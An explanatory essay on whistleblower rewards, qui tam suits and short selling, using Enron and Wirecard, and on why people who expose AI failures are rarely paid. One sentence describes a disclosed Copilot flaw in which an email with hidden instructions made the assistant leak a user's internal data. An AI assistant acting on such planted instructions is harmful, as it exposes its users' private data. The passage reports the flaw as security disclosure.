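# Financial rewards for exposing corporate wrongdoing, and whether they exist for AI failures

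## How a reward for exposing wrongdoing works, and what counts as an AI failure

In the United States, people can earn money by exposing corporate wrongdoing. Some bet against a company's shares before publishing what they know. Others sue on the government's behalf, or send a tip to a regulator, and collect part of what the wrongdoer pays. In May 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, awarded one whistleblower nearly $279 million, the largest award in its program's history at the time (SEC, 2023).

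A person who shows that an AI system is dangerous, broken or oversold usually earns little or nothing. Santiago (2026) reported one case in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*. A fellow on a federal innovation program joined the Department of Veterans Affairs in October 2020 and tested an AI tool meant to speed up decisions on disability benefits. His analysis of 716,000 claims showed that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated ones. The department withdrew the tool and removed him in July 2021. His only win so far came in September 2026, when a federal appeals court revived the whistleblower appeal that a federal board had dismissed.

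"AI failure" here means harmful, unsafe or falsely advertised behavior of an AI system, or a developer's failure to keep a safety commitment, whether or not anyone broke a law. A "finder" is anyone, inside or outside the company, who discovers and documents wrongdoing or an AI failure. Whether finders of AI failures can earn enough to justify the work and risk depends first on who would pay them.

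### Who pays

One way to profit from exposing wrongdoing is to sell a company's stock short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If they sell a borrowed share for $100 and buy it back for $60 after a fraud is exposed, they keep $40, minus the cost of borrowing. Some short sellers publish their research, in what is called a short report, hoping that the price will fall. No official has to approve the profit. If the price rises, the short seller loses money, and the loss has no upper limit.

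A person can also seek a reward through the courts. The False Claims Act, a US law from 1863, makes those who defraud the federal government pay up to three times its loss. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit and the person who brings it a relator.

Some agencies pay directly for information. If a person volunteers original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC awards them 10 to 30 percent of the sanction (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million, an average of about $2.4 million each (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates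 derivatives markets, granted 15 awards for almost the same total (Fuson, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, 2026).

Finally, the company itself may pay through a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who report flaws in its product. The company writes the rules, judges the reports and sets the payments, which are usually far below the awards described above.

### The finder's calculation

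Leave conscience aside for a moment, and the decision to report comes down to a comparison between what the finder can expect to receive and what reporting will cost. On money alone, a finder should report if

p × s × S > C

Here p is the chance that the report succeeds, s is the finder's share, S is the sanction (the money the wrongdoer has to pay) and C is the cost to the finder in work, career and legal risk.

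Suppose an engineer can document a fraud that would bring a $20 million sanction, and the law would give her 20 percent, or $4 million. If she puts the chance of success at one in ten, her expected reward is $400,000. Reporting would cost her $300,000 in lost pay, legal fees and months of work, so it is worth it, though not by much. If the chance is only one in twenty, the expected reward drops to $200,000 and she is better off keeping quiet.

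The real odds of an award can look much worse than one in twenty. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites SEC figures for fiscal 2024, when the agency received about 24,980 tips and 47 people received awards. That is about one award for every 530 tips. At those odds, a $4 million payout would be worth about $7,500 to a finder. But the ratio is a poor guide for anyone with good evidence, because most tips are of no use and awards often come years after the tip.

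A program can make reporting more attractive to whistleblowers without paying more, by paying sooner and with more certainty. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced rewards of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about certain frauds, payable once a tip leads to criminal charges. Most government programs make the whistleblower wait until the case and any appeals are over. The early payment doesn't rule out a larger award later.

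The formula is a simplified version of one that economists use. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model an employee who knows whether her firm has broken the law and must decide whether to file a case. Write R for the reward (the same thing as s × S), P for the harm the firm does her in retaliation, and f for the penalty she faces if the case fails and a court decides she made it up. She reports a guilty firm only if

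p × R − (1 − p) × f − P > 0

Even if f is zero, R has to be larger than P divided by p. The engineer with a one-in-ten chance and $300,000 to lose would need a reward of more than $3 million, which requires a sanction of more than $15 million. In the model, nobody reports if the reward is below some minimum.

The same inequality applies to liars, but p is lower because a court is less likely to convict an innocent firm. A well-designed program makes only true reports worth filing. Raising R alone can't do that, because it makes false reports more attractive too. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards need stiff penalties for fabrication and reasonably accurate courts. Beri and Baker point out that R also has a limit, because if the reward were larger than the sanction, a wrongdoer and a whistleblower could stage a violation together, pay the fine and split what was left of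 the reward.

As for C, Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent suffered harm to their careers. These are ranges because the record is incomplete for some people. Famous cases may well be harsher than ordinary ones, but people who stood to collect a reward also reported harm. In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) studied 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug makers, and half reported health problems from stress. *Money not major incentive for whistle-blowers*, an Arab News report on that research, adds that a case typically took five years to settle and that many of these whistleblowers could not find another job in the meantime.

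C can be higher still at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose in 2024 between signing a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. He didn't sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. With a one-in-ten chance of a reward worth 20 percent of the sanction, the sanction would have to be $100 million for the expected reward to cover a loss of that size. Kokotajlo could not have received a reward, because the dangers he wanted to talk about were not illegal and so there was no sanction to share.

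He spoke anyway, as do many others who, by the formula, would be better off staying silent. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases and a financial one in only 27 percent. This is weaker evidence against rewards than it looks, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. The sample also leaves out the people rewards are meant to persuade, those who knew something and kept quiet.

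### Four conditions for a worthwhile reward

The calculation can fail in several places, and it helps to separate them. Finding and documenting a failure pays only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone must or will pay. A law, a contract, a market or a company's own policy has to turn the finding into money.
2. The sum grows with the harm. Otherwise the worst failures, which are often the most expensive to investigate, pay no better than trivial ones.
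3. The finder can prove the finding, to whatever standard the payer uses.
4. The finder is eligible under the payer's rules.

According to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* page (2026), the new program covers only health care fraud and fraud on listed government programs. It has no category for AI, so an engineer with solid proof that a chatbot gives dangerous advice could not claim a reward. The program also excludes anyone who actively took part in the fraud, and it caps its early payment at $30,000 however large the fraud.

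An AI failure can be harder to prove than a forged invoice, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its developer can replace it before anyone checks. Anyone reporting a failure therefore needs records of repeated tests, and the payer needs an agreed standard for how often a system has to misbehave before it counts as a failure.

### Four kinds of AI failure

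Among AI failures, false claims about a system fit most easily into existing law. In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misleading clients about their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. Investor protection law already covers such claims, so the SEC can fine the company, and its whistleblower program could reward the person who reported it. But the program only covers sanctions above $1 million, far more than these two firms paid.

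A breach of law or contract can also lead to a payment. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years. Whether a finder is paid depends largely on which law or contract the company broke. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) describes a settlement, unrelated to AI, that began with a whistleblower. The two manufacturers allegedly failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in their contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Weak computer security would not normally earn a finder anything, but here it fell under a law that provides for rewards, because the companies had promised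 the federal government better security.

A security flaw lets an attacker turn a system against its owner or users. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant leak a user's internal data, without the user clicking on anything. Companies have their own interest in paying for such findings, because criminals might otherwise discover the flaws first. An engineer can usually confirm a report by repeating the attack. Most bug bounties developed around flaws of this type.

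The last category, harmful behavior that breaks no law, is the hardest to reward. The Veterans Affairs tool is an example. The fellow's complaint alleges gross mismanagement, which federal whistleblower law covers, but nobody had to pay a fine because software made veterans wait longer. S is therefore zero, which makes p × s × S zero regardless of the quality of the evidence or the size of the share.

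The other payers don't fill the gap. A short seller profits when a company's share price falls, but harm to third parties may never affect that price. The company itself could pay, but it would be paying for bad news about its own product and deciding which reports qualify. Even a willing outside funder would have to determine what the failure was without a statute or contract to judge it by.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose internal tests show that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model under competitive pressure, with weak safeguards, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. If investors relied on the false statements, a securities regulator might take an interest.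 A whistleblower could then earn a reward for exposing the false statements, but not for exposing the danger itself.

### Protection is not a reward

Much of the debate about AI whistleblowers concerns retaliation protection, which is law that forbids employers to punish people for speaking up. In the finder's calculation, protection lowers C, while a reward raises what is weighed against it. American law on financial fraud added protection first and rewards second, as Buccirossi and colleagues recount. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron and similar scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave whistleblowers extensive protection. Rewards from the financial regulators came later, with the Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

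Legal protection doesn't reduce C to zero. A court can order back pay for a wrongful firing, but it will struggle to detect a lost promotion or a job offer that a rival firm never made. Even a finder whom the law protected perfectly would gain nothing and lose the time she spent.

Even legal protection for AI whistleblowers is patchy. Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that the most important existing law for staff at frontier developers, California's general whistleblower statute, covered only reports of lawbreaking. California has since passed SB 53, which also protects some of these employees when they report catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public even if the company has broken no law. Measures like these make it safer to report the failures for which it is hardest to pay rewards,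 but they don't change S.

Protection from employer retaliation also doesn't help a finder who works outside the company. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were insiders, and the SEC figure they cite for its own program is 62 percent. According to the NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), fraud usually comes to light through people who run into it in the normal course of business. Outsiders may be able to find AI failures more easily, because anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, while few people can inspect a company's books. But internal test results and evidence that a developer has dropped a safety commitment are still in the hands of staff.

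Insiders and outsiders face different risks and can be paid by different sources. An insider risks her career, and insider trading law bars her from using confidential evidence to short her employer's shares. An outsider can short the shares, but he has to pay for his own testing, and the developer may ban his account or sue him for breaking its terms of use. Some companies offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith. Much like retaliation protection for employees, a safe harbor reduces the outsider's risk but doesn't pay him.

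## Short sellers at Enron and Wirecard

Critics of Enron, the American energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001, profited well from short selling its stock. But some short sellers who criticized Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020, waited years for its share price to fall, and prosecutors investigated them in the meantime.

### How a short sale pays

A short seller who publishes usually does the research first, because the strength of the evidence decides how much to bet. He then borrows shares through a broker, often from a pension fund or another long-term holder that lends them for a fee, and sells them. Only then does he publish his findings, disclosing that he will gain if the price falls. Once it has fallen, he buys the shares back and returns them. His profit is

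shares × (sale price − repurchase price) − borrowing fees − research cost

A short seller who sells one million borrowed shares at $50 and buys them back six months later at $30 makes $20 million before expenses. If the lender charges 10 percent a year on the original $50 million, half a year costs $2.5 million, which leaves $17.5 million before the cost of research. (In practice the fee moves with the share price.) If the price first doubles to $100, the short seller has a paper loss of $50 million and his broker will demand more collateral. If he can't supply it, he has to buy the shares back at the higher price, even if his research is correct.

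This makes short selling a poor way to act on a hunch. Suppose the price falls to $30 if investors believe the research and drifts up to $60 if they don't. The short seller earns $17.5 million in the first case and loses $12.5 million in the second, so he needs about a 42 percent chance of success to break even, before paying for any research. The engineer in the earlier example could sensibly report with a one in ten chance of success, because she stood to lose far less than she could gain.

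The reward also depends on how much money the finder starts with. US margin rules generally require collateral worth half the value of the shares sold, on top of the proceeds of the sale, so the trade above ties up $25 million. A retired accountant with the same evidence and $10,000 in savings could short 400 shares and make about $7,000, so she would do better to take her evidence to a fund.

### What Chanos read in Enron's filings

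Jim Chanos ran such a fund. His New York firm, Kynikos Associates, specialized in short selling and managed more than $1 billion. In February 2002 he explained his bet against Enron to a U.S. House committee. None of his firm's investment professionals was a lawyer or a certified public accountant, and none had dealt with Enron. They worked mainly from public filings and the press.

Chanos got the idea in October 2000, when a friend pointed him to an article by Jonathan Weil in the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* about how energy traders booked their profits. When Enron signed a long-term contract, it could estimate the profit over the contract's whole life and report the present value immediately. A contract that might earn $100 million over 20 years could add that amount, discounted, to the current year's earnings. If the estimate later proved too high, Enron would have to subtract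 the excess, and the easiest way to offset that loss was to sign a bigger contract with an equally optimistic estimate. Chanos had seen other companies get stuck in this cycle.

He then read Enron's annual report for 1999. Even with accounting that made its profits look higher, Enron earned only 7 percent before taxes on the capital it used. Chanos thought this capital cost Enron more than 7 percent a year, and probably closer to 9. By his estimate, Enron was losing about $2 a year on every $100 of capital while reporting a profit to its shareholders. That gap became his main argument against Enron, and he began shorting the shares in November 2000.

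It also bothered Chanos that Enron had organized entities, run by one of its own executives, apparently to trade with Enron itself. He and his staff read the footnotes about them in Enron's filings over and over but couldn't work out how the entities affected the company's finances. He was also concerned that senior executives were selling a lot of their own shares. Enron was telling analysts that its new business in trading broadband capacity might be worth $20 to $30 a share, when Kynikos was already betting against telecommunications companies because the industry had far too much capacity.

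From January 2001, Chanos invited Wall Street analysts to his office to discuss Enron. Many conceded that nobody could really analyze the company and that investors had to take it on trust, but they kept recommending the shares. Chanos blamed the fees that Enron paid to their banks. In February he presented the case against Enron at his firm's annual conference, and afterward the total short position in the company began to rise. When the chief executive, Jeff Skilling, abruptly resigned in August, Chanos increased his own short position.

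Enron's shares fell from over $80 in January 2001 to under 80 cents a year later. A short seller who held a position through the whole fall made about $79 a share before costs. Chanos did not tell the committee how much he made, but Sherman (2002), in *Enron*, an account of the press coverage for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, calls it a windfall for him and his clients. Enron's employees, who had 62 percent of their retirement plans in its shares, lost money, as did public pension funds. New Jersey's lost $60 million and Wisconsin's lost more than $45 million.

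Chanos never had to prove fraud. A low return on capital and some unreadable footnotes would have made a hopeless court case, but they were enough to justify a bet that the shares were overpriced. Of the four conditions for a worthwhile reward, short selling relaxes the need for proof most. The short seller only has to persuade investors, or wait until they change their minds because of later events.

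### What reporters and insiders added

Chanos left his part in the press coverage out of his testimony. He briefed Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, in February 2001, and she told Sherman that she would never have looked at Enron otherwise. She analyzed the finances herself and talked to skeptical analysts. Skilling called her questions unethical and hung up on her. In her March article, "Is Enron Overpriced?", she asked how exactly the company made its money. In May another short seller's tip helped Peter Eavis of TheStreet.com connect one of the mysterious entities to Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer.

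Short sellers do not deserve all the credit for the discovery, because Weil spotted the accounting problem before Chanos did. In July 2000, a source suggested that Weil look at Enron and a competitor, and he spent two months learning the rules for energy contracts. His editors never ran the story in the national edition.

Other reporters uncovered the details of the hidden partnerships with help from people who had inside knowledge. After Skilling resigned, Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller of *The Wall Street Journal* started reading Enron's filings, and sources close to the company gave the paper documents. In October Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. Smith and Emshwiller named two partnerships, linked them to losses and to a $1.2 billion drop in shareholders' equity, and reported that Fastow had made millions from them. A writer in Nieman Reports' *Looking for Answers in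 the Enron Story* recalls receiving a tip in November about another partnership, Chewco. Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, had tried to warn senior management about the accounts.

Short sellers worked out from public documents that Enron's profits were implausible and that it was hiding something. Reporters and insiders found out much of what it was hiding.

People who covered the story disagree about whether any of this brought Enron down. A deputy managing editor of the *Journal* told Sherman that Enron would have carried on without Smith and Emshwiller's articles. McLean thinks it would have gone bankrupt whether or not she wrote hers, according to Talking Biz News. She is probably right that a company earning less than its cost of capital could not have lasted forever. But under Enron's agreements with its partnerships, a falling share price could drain its cash, as traders were saying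 by the summer of 2001. Bad news could therefore speed up the collapse, so that fewer people bought overpriced shares in the meantime.

Of these people, only the short sellers stood to profit directly if the share price fell. The reporters earned salaries, though McLean and two colleagues later signed a book deal reportedly worth over $1 million. The insiders could not apply for an SEC award because the program did not exist yet.

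### Wirecard's critics

Wirecard processed card payments for online merchants. In February 2016 two British short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, published a 101-page report on it under the name Zatarra Research. They accused the company of fraud, corruption and money laundering, and of evading American restrictions on internet gambling. The shares fell by a quarter, according to GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*.

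Earl later told a German parliamentary inquiry that all his evidence came from open sources such as public filings (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/20 I*, 2021). Other investors had also become suspicious, and by the time Zatarra published, short sellers had borrowed and sold about 24 percent of Wirecard's shares. Earl attributed this partly to an acquisition in India, for which Wirecard seemed to be paying far more than the assets were worth.

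Short sellers who bought back in the days after the report made money, but those who kept their positions open lost money on paper for a long time. The shares had traded at a little over €40 before the report, and by September 2018, when Wirecard joined the DAX index of Germany's largest listed companies, they cost more than €190. Someone who had shorted a million shares at €40 would have had a paper loss of €150 million by then. John Hempton, an Australian fund manager, held a short position for roughly a decade.

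Meanwhile, the authorities investigated Wirecard's critics. BaFin, the German financial regulator, had pursued earlier critics, two of whom received suspended prison sentences for market manipulation. After the Zatarra report, it investigated Earl and Perring. Earl says he called BaFin's whistleblower line in January 2017, according to *Germany's long, lonely campaign*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by Focus Malaysia. Munich prosecutors then wrote to tell him they were considering a case against him.

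Earl told the Bundestag inquiry that the file his lawyer obtained seemed to contain an acknowledgement that the evidence in his report was accurate, and that the objections in it seemed to be mainly about how he had written the report. A member of parliament read out a note in which BaFin told the finance ministry that it could not rule out an "insider ring" because the suspects were mostly Israeli and British. Prosecutors dropped the case once Earl agreed to donate to a charity, without admitting guilt. He called this a shakedown, but accepted it rather than face a German trial of unknown length and cost. The Star's *Battling Wirecard's short sellers* (2020) reports that a British regulator had judged the German evidence against the short sellers "not sufficient". The German investigations still continued for four years.

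Earl also faced personal burdens that the formula for a short seller's profit leaves out. He lived under surveillance, for which he held Wirecard largely responsible. His children's school set up passwords so that no stranger could collect the children, and the local police put his phone number on rapid response.

His account is one side of the story. A law journal article, *Wirecard Accounting Scandal*, says that the Zatarra report contained demonstrably incorrect claims and was unlawful because its authors hid their identities. A short seller can be right that a company is fraudulent but wrong about some details. The market's reaction doesn't show which of a report's claims are true, and neither did Wirecard's collapse. The company fell because of missing cash, while the Zatarra report had centered on gambling payments and money laundering.

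### The inside source and the missing €1.9 billion

Internal documents again provided evidence that outsiders could not see. The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In January 2019 its reporter Dan McCrum and his colleagues published evidence of suspected forged contracts at the company's Singapore office, and the share price dropped sharply. Pav Gill, a lawyer who had worked for Wirecard there, later identified himself as the source.

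On February 18, 2019, BaFin banned investors from opening or enlarging short positions in Wirecard for two months. Reuters' *The ex-convict's tale* (2021) traces the decision to a sworn statement by a man named Harris, which prosecutors had emailed to BaFin the Friday before. Deutsche Welle's *Wirecard* (2022) quotes Fabio De Masi, who sat on the parliamentary inquiry, as saying the ban rested on a "wild conspiracy theory" that the news agency Bloomberg was plotting to blackmail the company.

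Bloomberg Law's *BaFin Asks Prosecutors to Investigate Wirecard Short Sellers* (2019) reports that in April BaFin asked prosecutors to investigate investors for what its spokeswoman called a "short attack". Its complaints also covered journalists at the *Financial Times*. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (2022) devotes a section to that decision. Prosecutors dropped the inquiry into the journalists in 2020 after finding no evidence that they had colluded with investors.

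Earl argued that BaFin frightened critics and also helped Wirecard raise more money, because investigating the critics but not the company gave investors the impression that the allegations were false. The timing supports him, since the Japanese group SoftBank agreed in the month of BaFin's complaint to a deal that would bring Wirecard about €900 million.

In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had inflated its profits in Dubai and Dublin. In response, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that the disputed revenue existed. In June Wirecard said that €1.9 billion in cash, a sum that BNN Bloomberg (2021) puts at $2.3 billion, had probably never existed. Within eight days its shares fell from above €100 to below €4, and the company filed for insolvency.

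Funds that were short in June 2020, including Chanos's firm, made a great deal of money. Shareholders lost nearly everything, and creditors were left with claims on a company whose main asset did not exist. The heads of BaFin and Germany's accounting watchdog lost their jobs. It isn't clear how much Earl made on the original Zatarra trade, but he described the experience as traumatic and costly.

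Gill's documents probably did more to expose Wirecard than any short report, but no public record shows that anyone rewarded him for them. Insider trading law barred him from shorting the shares, and Germany had no equivalent of the SEC's awards for tips about false accounts. The profits went to investors who had the capital to hold short positions in June 2020, including some who had found nothing themselves and relied on newspaper reports.

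### The auditors were paid to look

Enron and Wirecard both had auditors with access to records that Chanos and Earl could not see. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and even more for consulting. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade before refusing to sign those for 2019.

At the U.S. House hearing, Chanos said that outside auditors are "archeologists, not detectives". He could not think of one major American fraud in the previous ten years that an outside accounting firm or a big brokerage's analyst had uncovered. He said short sellers or financial journalists had exposed almost all of them. But researchers who have counted detected frauds credit short sellers with a much smaller share.

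Another witness, the energy executive David Sokol, objected that auditors inside companies catch fraud every day. Those at his own company had recently found that an employee had embezzled $1.7 million. Chanos replied that he had been talking about outside firms and major frauds. Sokol's example helps explain the pattern, because managers will happily pay someone to find out whether an employee is stealing from the company but are much less keen to pay someone to discover that they themselves are inflating the profits.

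Chanos cited a 1998 *Business Week* survey of just under 200 chief financial officers. Fifty-five percent said they had been asked to misrepresent their company's results and had refused, and another 12 percent said they had complied. An auditor who resists such pressure may lose the client, and Andersen also stood to lose its consulting fees from Enron.

Bevis Longstreth, a lawyer on the same panel, said that an auditor's real clients are the shareholders and the investing public, while a consultant works for management, and that one firm can't always serve both. Baruch Lev, an accounting professor at New York University, wanted shareholders to choose the auditor every five years. Either reform would reduce management's influence over auditors, but wouldn't pay them more for finding a fraud than for missing one.

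Auditors do not always stay quiet about a company that pays them. Wirecard also paid for KPMG's special audit, and KPMG's report badly damaged it. But KPMG was examining a specific public accusation, the press was waiting for the result, and KPMG had no earlier approvals of its own to defend. Andersen was in a harder position. The committee's chairman pointed out that the firm had discovered Enron's improper setup of Chewco, but perhaps did not report it promptly or properly. Andersen employees later destroyed Enron records, the subject of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002).

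Both companies' auditors faced consequences only after investors had lost their money. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, stopped auditing listed companies in 2002. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined Wirecard's auditor, EY, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on certain new audits.

A short seller profits at the expense of investors who bought the shares he sold at a price that turned out to be too high. The company he accuses has no say in whether he gets paid. This independence is the main advantage of short selling over an audit, but it is also why companies distrust the practice, since a short seller can profit from a false accusation if investors believe it.

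### False reports and trading ahead of them

Critics accuse activist short sellers of spreading alarm, profiting from the immediate fall in the share price and closing their positions before anyone can check their claims. Joshua Mitts found evidence of this in *Short and Distort* (2020), a study of 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell after an attack and then rebounded sharply. Mitts linked this pattern to options trading by the writers and estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion.

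Evidence on short sellers in general is more favorable. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou examined companies that regulators later penalized for misstating their accounts. Short selling in these companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more where the misconduct was worse. Short sellers were evidently good at identifying companies that were misstating their accounts. But most short sellers never publish anything, so this is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of short reports.

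Mitts's results suggest that it matters whether authors sign their reports. After a false report, a named author loses readers and therefore the ability to move prices next time, while a pseudonymous author can start again under another name. Even so, a rebound in the share price is an imperfect test of whether a report was false. The Zatarra report on Wirecard had hidden authors and caused a steep fall in the share price, followed by a long recovery. The next two years of trading would make it look like a smear, even though Wirecard was a fraud.

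Critics also object that short sellers trade before they publish. On its own this is a weak objection, because the trade is how short sellers get paid for their research. If they had to publish first, the price would fall before they could sell, and they would earn nothing. They are generally free to trade on their own analysis of public information, but what they tell readers about the trade is a harder problem.

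That was the issue in the US prosecution of Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him of one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four others. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* reports that he made at least $21 million from the scheme between 2018 and 2023. Prosecutors said he gave the public target prices while placing orders to close his own positions at very different prices, and concealed his financial ties to hedge funds.

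The announcement's main example is a bet on a rising price. In November 2018 Left told his followers that Citron was buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, then trading at about $144, and that he expected them to reach $165 before they fell to $120. Within two hours he had sold all the shares he had bought before the post, at around $150, for a profit of at least $960,000. He had exposed no wrongdoing at Nvidia, and made his money by moving the price with a recommendation he was not following.

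"There were no false statements," Left wrote after the verdict, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. In *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, the law firm Fenwick writes that the prosecution did not depend on his reports being untrue, and that regulators did pursue some of the companies he had criticized. Fenwick calls the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on his trading instead of the truth of his research.

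The verdict may not stand. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that Left asked for a mistrial after jurors used an outdated form and also found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. In *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* (2026), Wachtell Lipton also expected an appeal. The judge had scheduled sentencing for August 31.

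Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, fears that the case will scare short sellers into silence. He argues in Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that they will now worry about prosecution whenever they publish negative research and close their positions quickly. Short sellers can have honest reasons to close quickly, since doing so limits borrowing fees and protects them from a rebound like Wirecard's. They would also need far more capital if they had to hold their positions until the whole market agreed with them.

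But the case against Left rested heavily on the difference between what he told the public and what he did. Short sellers can avoid that problem by describing their plans accurately, and some have started to. The research firm Muddy Waters used to warn readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication. Muddy Waters added the words "possibly all" after prosecutors indicted Left in 2024, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

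## Short selling of AI companies

Chanos and Earl bet that companies' reported profits were false. A short seller can profit from an AI failure in the same way only if the company has listed shares, the failure matters to their value, and other investors don't know about it yet.

Most recorded AI failures don't involve a company that is easy to short. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. In 6,771 of them, about three quarters, it found no SEC-registered company that had provided or deployed the system. Some of the organizations involved may have shares on a foreign exchange, but often no company can be identified. In 3,828 cases someone had misused AI, for example to run a scam, and for 1,706 of these the records name neither a provider nor a deployer.

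### Which developers investors can short

Investors could not short any of the leading American AI labs on its own until Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic had sold shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

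The price then swung widely. The shares closed at $88.30 on the second day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). On November 24 they touched $76, and traders exchanged almost 500,000 options contracts by noon, some betting on a further fall and others on a rebound. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. By December 4 the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Someone who shorted at $76 and held on, whether or not they were right about Claude, would have been losing about $44 a share.

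Short interest in Anthropic, the number of its shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back, was rising in late November, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. A lockup bars insiders from selling for a period after a listing. When it ends, billions of extra shares could reach the market and push the price down, which is enough reason to short the stock. FitzGerald (2026), in *The "Jensen Effect"*, linked other bets against Anthropic to Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. Neither explanation involves a failure of Claude, so rising short interest is not a sign that investors have found one.

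Investors can short the other big developers only indirectly. Google's AI is part of Alphabet, Meta's is part of a large advertising business, and xAI, the developer of Grok, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI was still private in September 2026, when Allmendinger and colleagues linked it to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. A short seller could bet against one of OpenAI's investors, such as SoftBank, but many other things affect SoftBank's shares. They fell 14.5 percent on November 20 during a global sell-off, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

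### Why size and expectations matter

Suppose a failure will cost a company L once everyone knows about it, and investors already think there is a probability q that it exists. The share price then already allows for a loss of q × L, so proof of the failure takes only the rest off the company's value, V. A short seller with a position worth B gains, before costs,

B × (1 − q) × L / V

A short seller earns less from exposing a failure at a larger company. Suppose a failure will cost a company $10 billion and investors consider it 30 percent likely. The share price already reflects $3 billion of the loss, so proof removes the other $7 billion from the company's market value. If the company is worth $2 trillion, its shares fall 0.35 percent and a $50 million short position earns $175,000, which might not cover the cost of the research. If it is worth $20 billion, the same evidence of the same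 harm lowers the price by 35 percent and earns $17.5 million, a hundred times as much.

Investors seem to allow for AI failures in advance. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied how US share prices moved when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They excluded technology firms to focus on companies that use AI. They judged how well each company managed social risks by its existing ESG score, a rating of its environmental, social and governance record. Over the next two weeks, shares in companies with low scores did 4 percentage points worse than shares in those with high scores, after adjusting for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Ratings on privacy and data security mattered most. Options that pay out if a share price crashes also became relatively more expensive for companies with low scores.

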